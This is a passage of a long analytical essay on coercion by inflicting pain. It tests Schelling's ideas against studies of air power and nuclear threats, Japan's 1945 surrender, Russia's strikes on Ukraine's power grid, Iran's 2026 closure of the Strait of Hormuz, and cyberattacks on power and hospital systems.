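A country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack can hurt an enemy it has not beaten, but the enemy may not hand over what a military victory would have won. Whether it does depends on whether it sees a bargain worth taking. People easily confuse the ability to hurt an enemy with the ability to win concessions, because Schelling discusses both in the same chapter.

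Schelling's examples do little to support the second claim for countries of equal strength. In *The Diplomacy of Violence* he says that the United States traded Mexico City in 1847 for everything it wanted from the war, with a minimum of brutality. But the American army had fought its way to the city first. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, and Schelling counts this as a success for German violence because fear of it made the Danes submit. But Denmark was far weaker than Germany. Researchers testing whether pain works against a strong opponent have mostly started by studying bombing.

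### Bombing people and bombing armies

In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) asked why some governments change their behaviour under military threat and others don't. He studied five cases at length (Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq) and coded other air campaigns in an appendix. He argued that coercion in conventional wars works through denial, which means exploiting the enemy's military weaknesses so that it cannot reach its goals by fighting on. Contrary to the accepted view, he found that punishment, or threatening civilians, generally does not work in these wars.

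Pape argues that President Johnson's bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 failed and President Nixon's in 1972 succeeded because the North had changed its way of fighting. Guerrillas need few supplies, so bombing could do little to stop them, but in 1972 the North invaded with tanks and artillery that needed a lot of fuel and ammunition. On his account, the North was about as determined in both periods, American determination had if anything declined, and neither country's interests in South Vietnam had changed. North Vietnamese civilians had become less vulnerable, and the Americans attacked nearly the same military targets. The comparison is clever, though the success was modest. The agreement of January 1973 left North Vietnamese troops in the South, and they won the war two years later.

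Pape also explains why a threat that deters may fail to compel. A government usually values its own territory more than an attacker does, and it will take bigger risks to avoid a loss than an attacker will to make a gain. This helps the defender, which makes the threat in deterrence but receives it in compellence. Leaders tend to forget this and to overestimate what bombing will achieve. In August 1990 advocates of strategic bombing won approval for strikes on Iraqi power stations, partly, Pape says, because American defence experts did not remember that such campaigns had failed in Korea and Vietnam.

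Five years later, Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) tested the argument on every attempt to coerce by air power between 1917 and 1999. They counted 53 attempts, of which 19 (36 per cent) succeeded, according to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). They used a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of success while holding the others constant. Attempts were more likely to succeed when the target was militarily vulnerable, but neither the vulnerability of its civilians nor its type of regime made a difference. Demands that a country change its leaders were less likely to succeed, as one would expect if leaders decide whether to concede.

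This supports Pape, but it isn't an independent test, because the two studies share many campaigns. The 53 attempts may also be too few for the model to detect a modest effect of civilian suffering. The overall success rate is in line with other research. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five studies and concluded that compellence works about 35 per cent of the time.

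Schelling could accept all of this, since Pape limits his thesis to conventional wars. A nuclear attack might cause so much pain that a government would give in regardless of what its army could still do.

### Threats by nuclear states

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) asked whether countries with nuclear weapons are more likely to get what they demand. The chapter *Standoffs* in their 2017 book gives a fuller account. Their dataset, which Sechser compiled, covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. Some threats were made jointly, so the dataset contains 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have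 to use force.

| Comparison | Success rate with nuclear weapons or advantage | Success rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear challengers and all others | 20% | 32% |
| Challengers with a nuclear monopoly over the target, and all others | 16% | 33% |
| Nuclear and non-nuclear challengers, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| The same, against non-nuclear targets only | 24% | 40% |

Nuclear states did worse in every comparison. Sechser and Fuhrmann claim only that nuclear weapons gave no advantage, not that they were a handicap, because the gap in the third row could easily be due to chance. The result held when they measured arsenal size instead of possession, and when they relaxed the definition of success to allow partial compliance and fighting that killed fewer than a hundred people on the target's side.

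Their explanation starts from the fact that a nuclear weapon cannot seize anything. Most demands are for something the challenger could take by force if it were strong enough, such as a town or a strip of land, and a nuclear attack might destroy what the challenger wants. Carrying out the threat would also bring sanctions and isolation, and the challenger rarely has enough at stake to accept them. Iran kept its American hostages despite the American nuclear arsenal, and South Africa, which had a few nuclear bombs in the 1980s, could not make its neighbours stop helping the African National Congress.

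Planners who worry about Taiwan seem to think similarly. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional coercion in nuclear crises, quotes the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby, who wrote in 2021 that China could use its local conventional superiority to seize the island and leave other countries to decide that reversing the seizure was too difficult, costly and risky. China would first take the island by brute force, and only then rely on those countries' fear of a wider war.

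Sechser and Fuhrmann also found little sign that nuclear states are more willing than other states to raise the risk of an unintended war, as Schelling had suggested they might be. Nuclear states made a show of force in 78 per cent of cases and non-nuclear states in 74 per cent. Leaders apparently dislike giving up control. A country might overcome this reluctance by handing part of the decision to a machine. Lewis (2026), in *Credible Threats*, lists a forthcoming article by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz on coercive threats and automated nuclear systems.

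### Why another study found the opposite

Matthew Kroenig published a contrary result in the same issue. He argued that a country with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. By Powell's formula, a country that would accept a 1 per cent risk of disaster would accept nearly 2 per cent if a larger arsenal halved its expected losses. In a roundtable that the online academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF published on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser objected that this does not answer the older case against superiority when both sides can destroy each other. The objection has force, because a leader who expects to lose either fifty cities or a hundred may not care much about the difference.

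Kroenig tested his theory on 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear states and found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. Higgins's reanalysis, *Survivability Not Superiority*, describes the data as 26 disputes between pairs of states, so the 52 observations count each dispute twice, once from each side.

Kroenig (2013) also attacked his rivals' dataset on a political science blog. He said that almost nothing in it predicted whether threats succeeded, and that in some of the models weak states made more effective threats than strong ones. He thought this contradicted two thousand years of thinking about power, and he reversed Thucydides' line that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. A reader replied that the Athenians' threats to the island of Melos, the occasion for that line, had failed. The Melians refused to submit, so Athens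 took the island, killed the men and sold the women and children.

Melos illustrates why the two studies disagree. Athens won but its threat failed, so the case counts as a success or a failure depending on which outcome a researcher measures. Kroenig used a well-established collection of international crises that mixes the two measures. Many studies of this kind treat the Gulf War of 1991 as an American success, although Iraq had rejected the demand to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to drive it out. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an analysis which found that about 85 per cent of the observations in the crisis collection contain no coercive threat. The collection lists the rescue of hostages in the Congo in 1964 as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither country demanded anything of the other. *Militarized Compellent Threats*, the paper that introduced Sechser's dataset, adds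 that the older collections do not separate threats meant to deter from threats meant to compel.

Sechser's data are therefore better suited to testing whether threatened pain brings concessions, but they have problems too. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* pointed out that some results may depend on arbitrary decisions about which state was the challenger. The reviewer's example was the Cuban missile crisis, in which the Soviet Union moved first by sending missiles to Cuba, but the United States made the demand. The reviewer also noted that ambitious or endangered countries are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which may distort any comparison with countries that did not.

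Most of the cases in both studies also involved no nuclear threat. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found one in only 12 per cent of the demands nuclear states made in Sechser's data, and in 17 per cent of Kroenig's cases. They looked instead for every time since 1945 that a state had demanded a change and backed the demand with an open or implied nuclear threat. They found ten and judged that three had worked, against Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1962 and China in 1969.

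Two of the three are doubtful victories. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev removed his missiles from Cuba because he feared an American invasion that would turn nuclear, but Kennedy also promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. In 1969, after Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on the border, the Soviet Union wanted China to return to border talks. It practiced bombing mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, which had no effect. Then Soviet diplomats began asking other governments how they would react to a strike on the real sites. The Chinese leaders were badly frightened and agreed to talk, but conceded nothing in the talks. Downes and Glaser count this as a success because Moscow had demanded only talks, while Sechser and Fuhrmann call it a failure because of the talks' outcome.

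The Stimson Center objects to treating such crises as interchangeable data points, because so much of each outcome depended on the leaders' personalities, mistakes and luck. It was criticizing advocates of nuclear superiority, but the objection also applies to the sceptics' figures.

### Threats that leave no record

Even a perfect list of threats would not measure how much power a country gets from its weapons, because countries choose what to demand. A post on Duck of Minerva gives the example of a strong state that demands 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and a weak one that demands 30 per cent. If each succeeds half the time, the strong state still gets three times as much.

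Victims also choose whether to resist. Suppose a nuclear power has quarrels with a hundred weaker countries, and sixty of them give way before it threatens anything. The other forty are the most stubborn, and only eight of them give in when threatened. A researcher counting only the threats would record a success rate of 20 per cent, though the nuclear power got its way in 68 of the hundred quarrels. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* presents evidence that something like this happens. Superiority is associated with victory in crises between states with arsenals of similar size, but not when one arsenal is much larger. The paper's explanation is that a hopelessly outmatched country normally gives in before a crisis begins, so those that enter one have something vital to defend.

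Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states failed because they picked harder fights. Demands over territory or leadership are harder to win, but they made up 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands, compared with 72 per cent of other states' demands. A model that estimated the chance of a threat and the chance of its success together gave much the same result. These checks are sensible, but neither can show what a country would have demanded without its weapons.

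Downes and Glaser doubt that there are many silent successes, in which a government concedes before it is threatened. A government that expects a nuclear threat has good reason to wait, because the threat may never come and the government can still give in if it does. A concession worth a nuclear threat would also be large enough for historians to notice, and they know of none. Some scholars have suggested that the American recognition of communist China was such a concession, because it came after China had built the bomb, but the United States also wanted an ally against the Soviet Union. Downes and Glaser's argument is convincing for large concessions but less convincing for small ones, or for things that a weaker country never tried to do.

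Downes and Glaser think that selection changes what to expect. When both sides know that a dispute may become nuclear, those that are weak or don't care much drop out early, and those that remain are fairly evenly matched. The outcome then depends on how each side signals its determination, and can't be predicted from their arsenals. If the nuclear threat comes as a surprise, the victim has had no chance to drop out, and the balance of nuclear weapons should matter more. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), the final version of their article, keeps this distinction, and its clearest example of surprise is Japan.

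### Why Japan surrendered

Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistics leave out Japan because they exclude demands made by states already at war. Japan is still the most important case for Schelling, who treats it as his great exception.

On 26 July 1945 the Allies demanded that Japan's armed forces surrender unconditionally and threatened "prompt and utter destruction". After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, President Truman promised a "rain of ruin from the air" if Japan still refused. Early on 9 August the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria, the part of north-east China that Japan controlled, and later that morning the second bomb hit Nagasaki. Of the six men who directed Japan's war effort, three would accept the Allied terms if the emperor kept his position, and three wanted further conditions. That night Emperor Hirohito sided with the first group, but he had to intervene again on 14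 August before the government accepted.

The historian Richard Frank gives most weight to the bombs. By 7 August most members of the cabinet knew that more might fall on other cities, and Hirohito spoke of a "new and most cruel bomb" when he announced the surrender. The bomb also spoiled the army's plan to kill so many invading Americans that the United States would offer better terms. The prime minister, Kantarō Suzuki, told American interrogators after the war that a country with such a weapon would not need to invade. This evidence needs some care, since the bomb gave Japan's leaders an honourable excuse for surrendering. They had also not surrendered after American aircraft burned more than sixty cities, and the army minister wanted to fight on even after Nagasaki.

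Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, another historian, thinks the Soviet attack mattered more. The Soviet Union had been neutral in the Pacific war, and Japan hoped it would arrange a compromise peace. The invasion ended that hope and gave the army a second great enemy. The six leaders met to discuss surrender three days after Hiroshima but only hours after the Soviet attack. But by the foreign minister's account, Hirohito had told him on 8 August, before the Soviet declaration of war, to end the war quickly.

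Pape argues that Japan surrendered because its military position had become hopeless. The blockade had cut off its oil and most of its other imports, and its army could no longer expect to hold the home islands. Hirohito complained on the night of 9 August that the defences on a likely invasion beach near Tokyo were not ready, though the army had promised they would be. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey went further, concluding in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered before the end of the year without the bombs, the Soviet attack or any plan to invade, though nobody can test that claim. But Japan's position had been getting worse for a year, so hopelessness alone does not explain why the government gave in that week, or why half of its leaders still wanted to hold out.

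If the atomic bombs caused Japan's surrender, fear of further pain made its government give up within nine days of the first bomb, while several million of its soldiers were still under arms. That would be the best evidence for Schelling's view of pain as a means of bargaining. But a country attacking another nuclear power would face an enemy that, unlike Japan, could hit back.

If the Soviet invasion made Japan surrender, it did so by removing Japan's last chance of a better outcome. That is coercion by denial, and Schelling's great exception would largely disappear. If the blockade and the state of the army were decisive, Japan surrendered because it had lost the war, much as Germany did in 1918. Neither explanation affects his claim that nuclear weapons can hurt an enemy before its army is beaten, but both would mean that this ability has never yet brought a surrender.

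Downes and Glaser think that it may be impossible to say which shock influenced the emperor most, but that the bombs played at least a significant part. This seems right, because the two shocks came three days apart and Suzuki's argument mixes pain with military failure. All three explanations also have to account for the American reply of 11 August, which placed the emperor under the Allied commander and left Japan's form of government to its people. The reply gave Hirohito a way to surrender that he could accept, though it was not quite a promise. Schelling's condition that the victim must see some relief in complying was probably as important as the amount of pain.

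### Deterrence

Nearly all of this evidence concerns compellence. The ability to hurt without winning may matter more for deterrence, because a country that only wants to be left alone does not need to seize anything. It also benefits from the defender's advantages that Pape describes. A small country that could never defeat its enemy's army might still be able to hurt the enemy enough to deter an attack. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that nuclear weapons may deter even though they don't help to compel.

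Successful deterrence is hard to count because nobody makes a demand and no crisis begins. A government that considered an attack and decided against it seldom says so, and its archives may stay closed for decades. Sechser's dataset deliberately excludes deterrence, so the poor record of nuclear compellence doesn't show that nuclear weapons have little effect on what countries do. But the absence of an attack is only weak evidence that deterrence worked, since the other country may never have wanted to attack.

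The crises that did occur provide a little evidence. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* reports that having a larger arsenal than a nuclear-armed opponent does not make that opponent less likely to start a crisis. This is what we would expect if countries are deterred by the harm they would suffer, which a smaller arsenal can also inflict, rather than by the prospect of losing. The finding does not show how much difference it makes to have nuclear weapons at all.

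Countries without nuclear weapons have sometimes attacked countries that had them, as Syria attacked Israel in 1973. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, evidently not expecting a nuclear response over islands with fewer than two thousand inhabitants. When the Argentines refused Britain's demand to leave, Britain had to send an army to remove them.

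## Hurting an undefeated enemy with missiles, drones and blockade

Schelling's third premise requires a weapon, not necessarily nuclear, that can reach people while their army is still intact and do decisive harm. Germany's V-2 could reach them but was too inaccurate to do decisive harm. Most missiles and drones of the 2020s carry no more explosive than a V-2, and many carry far less, but they can hit a particular transformer or oil tanker that a great many people depend on. Russia and Iran have used them against enemies they had not beaten.

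### Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power system

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and failed to take Kyiv. Its army has been fighting in the east and south ever since, and its aircraft mostly stay out of the rest of the country because Ukraine's air defences would shoot them down. Since October 2022, Russia has launched missiles and long-range drones at power stations, substations and gas facilities far behind the front. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) describes a new campaign every autumn, timed to take effect as temperatures fall.

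A power grid suits this kind of attack. Power stations have to produce electricity at almost the moment people use it, and most of it passes through a limited number of large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace. If supply falls short, the operator has to cut off some districts, usually in rotation, to keep the whole system from failing. Homes then lose light and also water pumps, lifts and district heating, which all run on electricity. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) describes a woman who fears for her mother in a Kyiv apartment building that depends on electricity.

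The International Energy Agency estimated that by the end of 2023 Russia had occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of Ukraine's generating capacity. Strikes between March and May 2024 knocked out about another 9 gigawatts, roughly half of the country's peak winter demand. Ground troops rather than missiles caused part of the total loss, capturing the 6-gigawatt Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in the second week of the invasion.

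Ukraine repaired part of the damage each year, and Russia attacked again. In January 2026 one attack left nearly 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv, about half the total, without heating in freezing weather. On 13 October Russian strikes significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. Two days later, according to Global Rift, the head of the grid operator advised businesses and households to get their own power sources. In early November strikes cut off another 600,000 people in the Dnipropetrovsk region (RFE/RL, *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity*). Vivdych's *Fix it, get hit again* (2026) reports that the operator extended round-the-clock outages to most of the country for 4 December. Two days later President Zelenskyy warned that Russia was preparing more strikes to cause a blackout (NV, *Zelenskyy warns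 Russia is preparing new strikes to plunge Ukraine into blackout*, 2026).

Repair crews have kept the system going. They restored power to almost 15 million consumers in November, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua's *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026), though that figure probably counts many homes more than once. The site also reports more than 40 strikes on energy sites in the first three days of December. Ukraine's energy minister says that Russia targets the crews too. An attack in Kyiv on 2 December killed three energy workers, and ten more were hurt in Kyiv and two other regions (h.ua's *Російські атаки пошкодили енергетику в шести областях* (2026)). Like the Allies at Leuna, Russia has to keep hitting the same sites because workers keep repairing them.

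### Why the blackouts have not ended the war

Russia has been attacking Ukraine's power grid for more than four years, nearly as long as the Allies bombed Germany, and Ukraine has not surrendered. But Ukrainians have become more willing to compromise. In polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, the share who rejected giving up any territory fell from more than 80 per cent in 2022 to a little over half in 2025. It is hard to say how much of this change the power cuts caused, because there were also heavy losses at the front and doubts about American support during those years.

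The size of Russia's demands probably matters more. Russia wants land its army has not managed to take, and limits on Ukraine's armed forces. Many Ukrainians expect that giving in would only make the next invasion easier. Schelling's kind of bargain requires Russia to persuade them otherwise, which it has done little to do.

The strikes also work partly by denial, since arms factories and railways run on the same grid as apartment buildings. As with the blockades Schelling discusses, the attacker doesn't have to choose between punishment and denial. The American Institute for the Study of War reported in November that intercepted Russian plans called for systematic attacks on power generation and transmission, which would serve either purpose. A United Nations commission has accused Russia of crimes against humanity over the strikes.

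Ukraine can also hurt Russia without first defeating its army. It has fewer missiles than Russia, but its drones have repeatedly set fire to Russian oil refineries. Cheap long-range weapons have given both countries some ability to do this, but neither has made the other give in.

### Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the senior leadership. Iran could not keep American and Israeli aircraft out of its airspace and had no hope of defeating either country's forces. It fired missiles at Israel and at American bases around the Persian Gulf, and on 4 March declared the Strait of Hormuz closed.

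The Strait of Hormuz is the only way out of the Gulf by sea, and before the war about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through it. Iran could disrupt this traffic without a navy able to hold the strait. It attacked about twenty merchant ships in the first two weeks with drones, missiles and small boats, and later laid mines. Insurers raised their rates and shipowners kept away. Traffic had averaged about 138 ships a day before the war, but tanker traffic soon fell to nearly zero.

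Oil cost a little over $70 a barrel in February. It passed $100 on 8 March and peaked at $115, according to Ship & Bunker's *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist* (2026), although other accounts put the peak at $126. Between March and September, the world's oil supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to IEA figures reported in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). That was between 7 and 8 per cent of the total, and the IEA called it the largest supply disruption in the oil market's history.

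A ceasefire in April did not reopen the strait for long. After talks in Islamabad failed, the American navy began blockading Iran's own ports on 13 April. On 17 June the two presidents signed a fourteen-point memorandum to end the war and both blockades. The agreement lasted about three weeks. Iran struck several ships in early July, American aircraft attacked Iranian forces around the strait, and the United States restored its blockade on 14 July.

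In September negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade (The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026)). President Trump turned down Iran's offer (Edwards' *Why Trump rejected Iran’s Hormuz deal but kept the negotiating channel open* (2026)). At the start of December Trump said he was no longer looking for an agreement. Mohsen Rezaei, a senior Iranian figure, insisted that the strait would stay closed until the United States met Iran's demands (Israel National News' *Iran challenges Trump over Hormuz, refuses to back down on seven demands* (2026)).

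How closed the Strait of Hormuz is depends on whether one counts visible ships or oil. In early December about eight ships a day were crossing with their transponders on, 6 per cent of the pre-war level, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). But the Gulf was exporting about 13 million barrels of crude a day in November, some 80 per cent of its pre-war level. An Associated Press report, Naharnet's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (2026), explains the difference. About two-thirds of the oil goes through the strait in tankers that cross at night with transponders and mobile phones off, using a lane near Oman that American forces protect. The rest goes by pipeline to ports outside the strait. Brent crude was about $93 on 4 December (AsiaOne's *Oil inches up after more than 2% drop* (2026)), still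 roughly 30 per cent above its pre-war price.

### Who gained from the closure

*Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) makes the strongest claims for Iran's success. It argues that Iran had spent twenty years preparing for a different kind of war from the one the United States and Israel set out to fight. In 2005 the Revolutionary Guards adopted a "mosaic defence", in which local commanders could keep fighting if an attack killed their superiors. Iran then only had to survive, while striking the Gulf states and closing the strait, until the United States and Israel no longer thought the war was worth it. The paper argues that Iran gained leverage this way despite its military inferiority, and negotiated in June from a stronger position than before the war.

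The article says that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace, but it came out on 14 July, the day the American blockade resumed, and Iran's position has since got a lot worse. Annual inflation was close to 89 per cent in October, and food prices had more than doubled in a year, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf oil exports* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera. Iran began the war with 136 million barrels of oil stored outside the region, mostly in tankers off Malaysia and Singapore, and has now sold all of it. The Associated Press expected Iran's oil revenue to reach zero as early as mid-December. Hamidreza Azizi of the International Crisis Group, quoted in the same report, thinks that the continuing flow of other countries' oil has weakened Iran's leverage.

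Daniel Byman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wrote *Iran’s Strait of Hormuz Gambit and the Limits of U.S. Military Power* during the first American blockade, which he called "blockading the blockaders". He expected neither side to win clearly. He described the war as a contest of endurance in which Iran could bear more, because its government was fighting for survival while most Americans wanted the war to be over and petrol to be cheaper. This is the defender's advantage that Pape describes, and it may explain why Iran has held out. It is not enough to predict which side will give way first, since the Iranian government also has to worry that 89 per cent inflation will weaken its hold on the country.

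Iran's supporters and critics mostly argue about whether the pain Iran inflicted worked. Yilma Makonnen's *Destruction is Not Strategy* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) uses *Arms and Influence* to explain why the much greater violence of the United States and Israel did not, and identifies four failures. The two countries kept changing their demands, from nuclear limits to Iran's missiles, its allies and even its government, so Iran could not tell what would satisfy them. They killed the supreme leader at the outset, which left little to threaten except destruction on a scale that nobody believed they would carry out. By killing so many leaders, they damaged the institutions that would have had to agree to concessions and enforce them. They also treated stopping Iran from doing something as the same as making it submit in public.

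The third point has some independent support. Byman reports that in the first round of talks, the Pakistani mediators spent more time helping the Iranians negotiate with one another than with the Americans. Makonnen seems right that the lack of a stable demand did the most harm, although even a clear demand might have failed. Horowitz and Reiter found that air campaigns were less likely to succeed when they aimed at a change of leaders, and Iran's government had good reason to think this war had that aim.

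The June memorandum is the best evidence that the closure won Iran anything. The United States stopped fighting and lifted its blockade without getting most of what it had gone to war for. But Iran also agreed to reopen the strait, so to a large extent each country was making concessions to stop the harm the other was doing. The closure seems to have given Iran real leverage in the spring, but that leverage had shrunk by December because the oil market had adapted.

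The threat to close the strait had also failed as a deterrent. Trump's military advisers warned before the war that Iran might do it, but Trump expected Iran to give in first. After Hiroshima, everyone could see what an atomic bomb did, but before this war, Iran's ability to close the strait had been a subject for war games. Iran's enemies took the threat seriously only after Iran carried it out, so it may deter more effectively next time.

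### Harm through third parties

Iran hurt the United States mainly by hurting other countries, whereas Schelling pictured war as a contest between two homelands, each defended by an army. According to an analysis from the Stimson Center, Iran sent more than 750 missiles and 2,000 drones across the region in the first ten days, but aimed only about 180 of them at Israel. More than 1,600 were fired at the United Arab Emirates, which had not attacked Iran. American officials called this reckless flailing, but according to the analysis, Iran was using shared risk much as Schelling had suggested, so that the Gulf governments and the oil markets would put pressure on Washington.

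Schelling's theory fits this better than his history does. A kidnapper hurts a child to move the parents. But parents care more about their child than about the ransom, and it is much less clear how much an American president cares about a hotel in Dubai or a petrol queue in Hanoi. About 84 per cent of the crude oil that used to pass through the strait went to Asia, so most of the people who suffered worst were not the people from whom Iran wanted concessions.

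Americans did pay more for fuel, because oil has a world price. The United States uses about 20 million barrels a day, so at $21 a barrel above the pre-war price, the extra cost comes to $420 million a day, or about $1.25 for each American. At the peak it was two or three times as much. These figures overstate the national loss, since the United States produces a great deal of oil and much of the money went to American companies. A president facing elections will worry about petrol prices, but this is not the kind of pain Schelling had in mind.

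Jason Ladnier's *Conflict-Driven Chokepoint Disruptions* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) explains why so few attacks can do so much damage. It describes world trade as a network of spokes that meet at a small number of hubs. Because using the hubs is efficient, few alternatives exist, so a threat to one hub spreads costs far beyond the ships that are attacked. Ladnier notes that the United States tried every economic tool it had within weeks of the closure, and none helped because the oil had no other way out.

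The same markets that spread the harm also weaken it. Suppose that the average tanker carries a million barrels. The oil leaving through the strait in November would then have needed about 260 trips. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, counted at least 18 tankers hit that month, or about 7 per cent of those trips. If every hit destroyed a ship worth $100 million and a cargo worth $93 million, the expected loss per barrel would be

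0.07 × ($100 million + $93 million) / 1 million ≈ $13.50

At its peak, the cost of shipping oil to Asia had risen by about $30 a barrel, so an owner who thought only about money could still profit. This calculation is rough, because tanker sizes vary and most of the ships survived. It also leaves out the crews, and 26 seafarers have died since the war began. But it suggests why Iran could not keep the oil in: even if the voyage was frightening, somebody would still make it for enough money.

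Third parties also adapted. *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (Pan, 2026) reports that China cut its imports and refinery output. Gulf countries plan to spend $20 billion to $30 billion on pipelines that avoid the strait. Third parties may also blame the country attacking them rather than the one it wants them to influence. The Stimson Center's analysis acknowledged that Gulf anger at Iran was real, but predicted that those governments would press for peace anyway because they had so much to lose. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates did send delegations to Khamenei's funeral. Shuker and Milburn take this as a sign of who had won, though the two governments might equally have been acting out of prudence.

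### How this compares with a nuclear attack

| | Russia's strikes on the grid | Iran's closure of Hormuz | Large nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Millions cold and without power, relatively few direct deaths | Fuel shortages and high prices in many countries, 26 seafarers dead | Tens of millions dead |
| Speed | More than four years so far | Shipping nearly stopped within days, economic damage over months | About half an hour by missile |
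| Reversibility | Power often returns in hours or days, power stations take years to rebuild | Ships return when owners feel safe, damaged gas and oil plants need rebuilding | Very little |
| Can the victim stop it by force? | Partly, with air defences | Partly, with escorts and air strikes | Only by destroying or intercepting nearly all the weapons |

Countries can hurt an undefeated enemy without nuclear weapons, but they have not managed to hurt it so badly, or so fast, that it has no time to respond. By the end of 2025, the United Nations had confirmed about 15,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine from all the fighting since the invasion. The true figure is higher because UN staff cannot work in the cities Russia has occupied, but the Hiroshima bomb killed several times as many people as the confirmed total.

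The conventional attacker also still has to win something like Brodie's battle of attrition, in which a defence that stops most of an attack is worth a great deal. Ukraine shoots down or jams most of the drones Russia sends, and each one that gets through damages one site, so Russia has to send hundreds more the next night. Iran has to keep finding and hitting tankers. American escorts could not end the attacks, but by October they had helped bring crude exports almost back to normal.

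These attackers can still offer relief, though, because some of the harm they do is reversible. Iran can tell ships they are safe to pass, and Russia can stop firing and let crews make repairs. This makes blockade and blackout better suited to bargaining than nuclear attack, at least in theory. Ladnier's distinction between routes and plants matters here, because a strait can reopen in weeks once the attacks stop, but a ruined refinery has to be rebuilt even if the two governments reach an agreement.

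The gap in severity depends on what people can do without. Ukrainians can survive a blackout with stoves, generators and blankets, though some will die. Much of the Gulf's drinking water comes from coastal desalination plants within easy range of Iran. According to the Stimson Center's March analysis, wider attacks on these plants could threaten the water supply of tens of millions of people. A desert city that lost its water in summer would have only days to repair the damage or give in. Iran has strong reasons not to attack the plants. Azizi thinks Iran attacks single tankers because hitting the region's energy infrastructure could provoke a much wider war, and hitting its water supply surely could too.

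## What intruders in power, water and hospital systems have been able to do

Hackers can reach a country's power stations and hospitals without getting past its army, navy or air defences. They fit Schelling's third premise even better than drones do, since Ukraine can shoot at a drone. They need infrastructure access, the ability to operate or disrupt systems such as power, water, hospitals or payments. People can gain it by breaking in, or the owner can put them in charge. All the attacks in the table began with a break-in. The attacks on Costa Rica and Change Healthcare used ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key.

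| Attack | Who was affected | How long | Demand | Concession | How service came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western and central Ukraine, power, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours | None | None | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Kyiv, power, 2016 | Homes and firms using about a fifth of the city's power that night | About an hour | None | None | Staff restored power by hand |
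| Costa Rica, government, 2022 | Taxpayers, importers, public employees and patients in a country of 5 million | About two months for tax and customs | $10 million, later $20 million | None | Paper forms, then rebuilt systems |
| Change Healthcare, US health payments, 2024 | Pharmacies, hospitals and patients nationwide | Two weeks for most pharmacy claims, about nine months for the last services | A ransom | $22 million | The company rebuilt its systems |
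| US water systems, 2026 | Customers of some of the 100 or so systems attacked | July to at least late August | None reported | None known | Staff ran equipment by hand |
| British power plant, 2026 | No known loss of supply | Four days | None reported | None known | The rest of the grid covered the gap |

### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders in the computers of three Ukrainian power companies switched off dozens of substations. They had taken over the companies' industrial control systems, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring it to everyone within about six hours. The attack also ruined some control equipment, so the companies ran parts of the network by hand for months.

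A power company's customer is usually a household, so 225,000 customers might be 560,000 people, nearly as many as lost power on one bad night of Russian air strikes in October 2026. The hackers did this remotely, but they had spent more than a year and a half preparing, while Russia can launch more missiles the next night.

The second attack came almost exactly a year later and hit a large substation north of Kyiv. According to a later analysis by the security company Dragos, the intruders hoped that restoring power would physically damage equipment. Such damage could have kept the equipment out of service for much longer, but this part of the attack failed.

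Hackers have added little to Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid since the full-scale invasion. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders stopped a cyberattack on an energy company that supplied about two million people. Hackers caused an outage that October, but it coincided with a mass missile attack that did far more damage.

### Criminals against a government and an insurer

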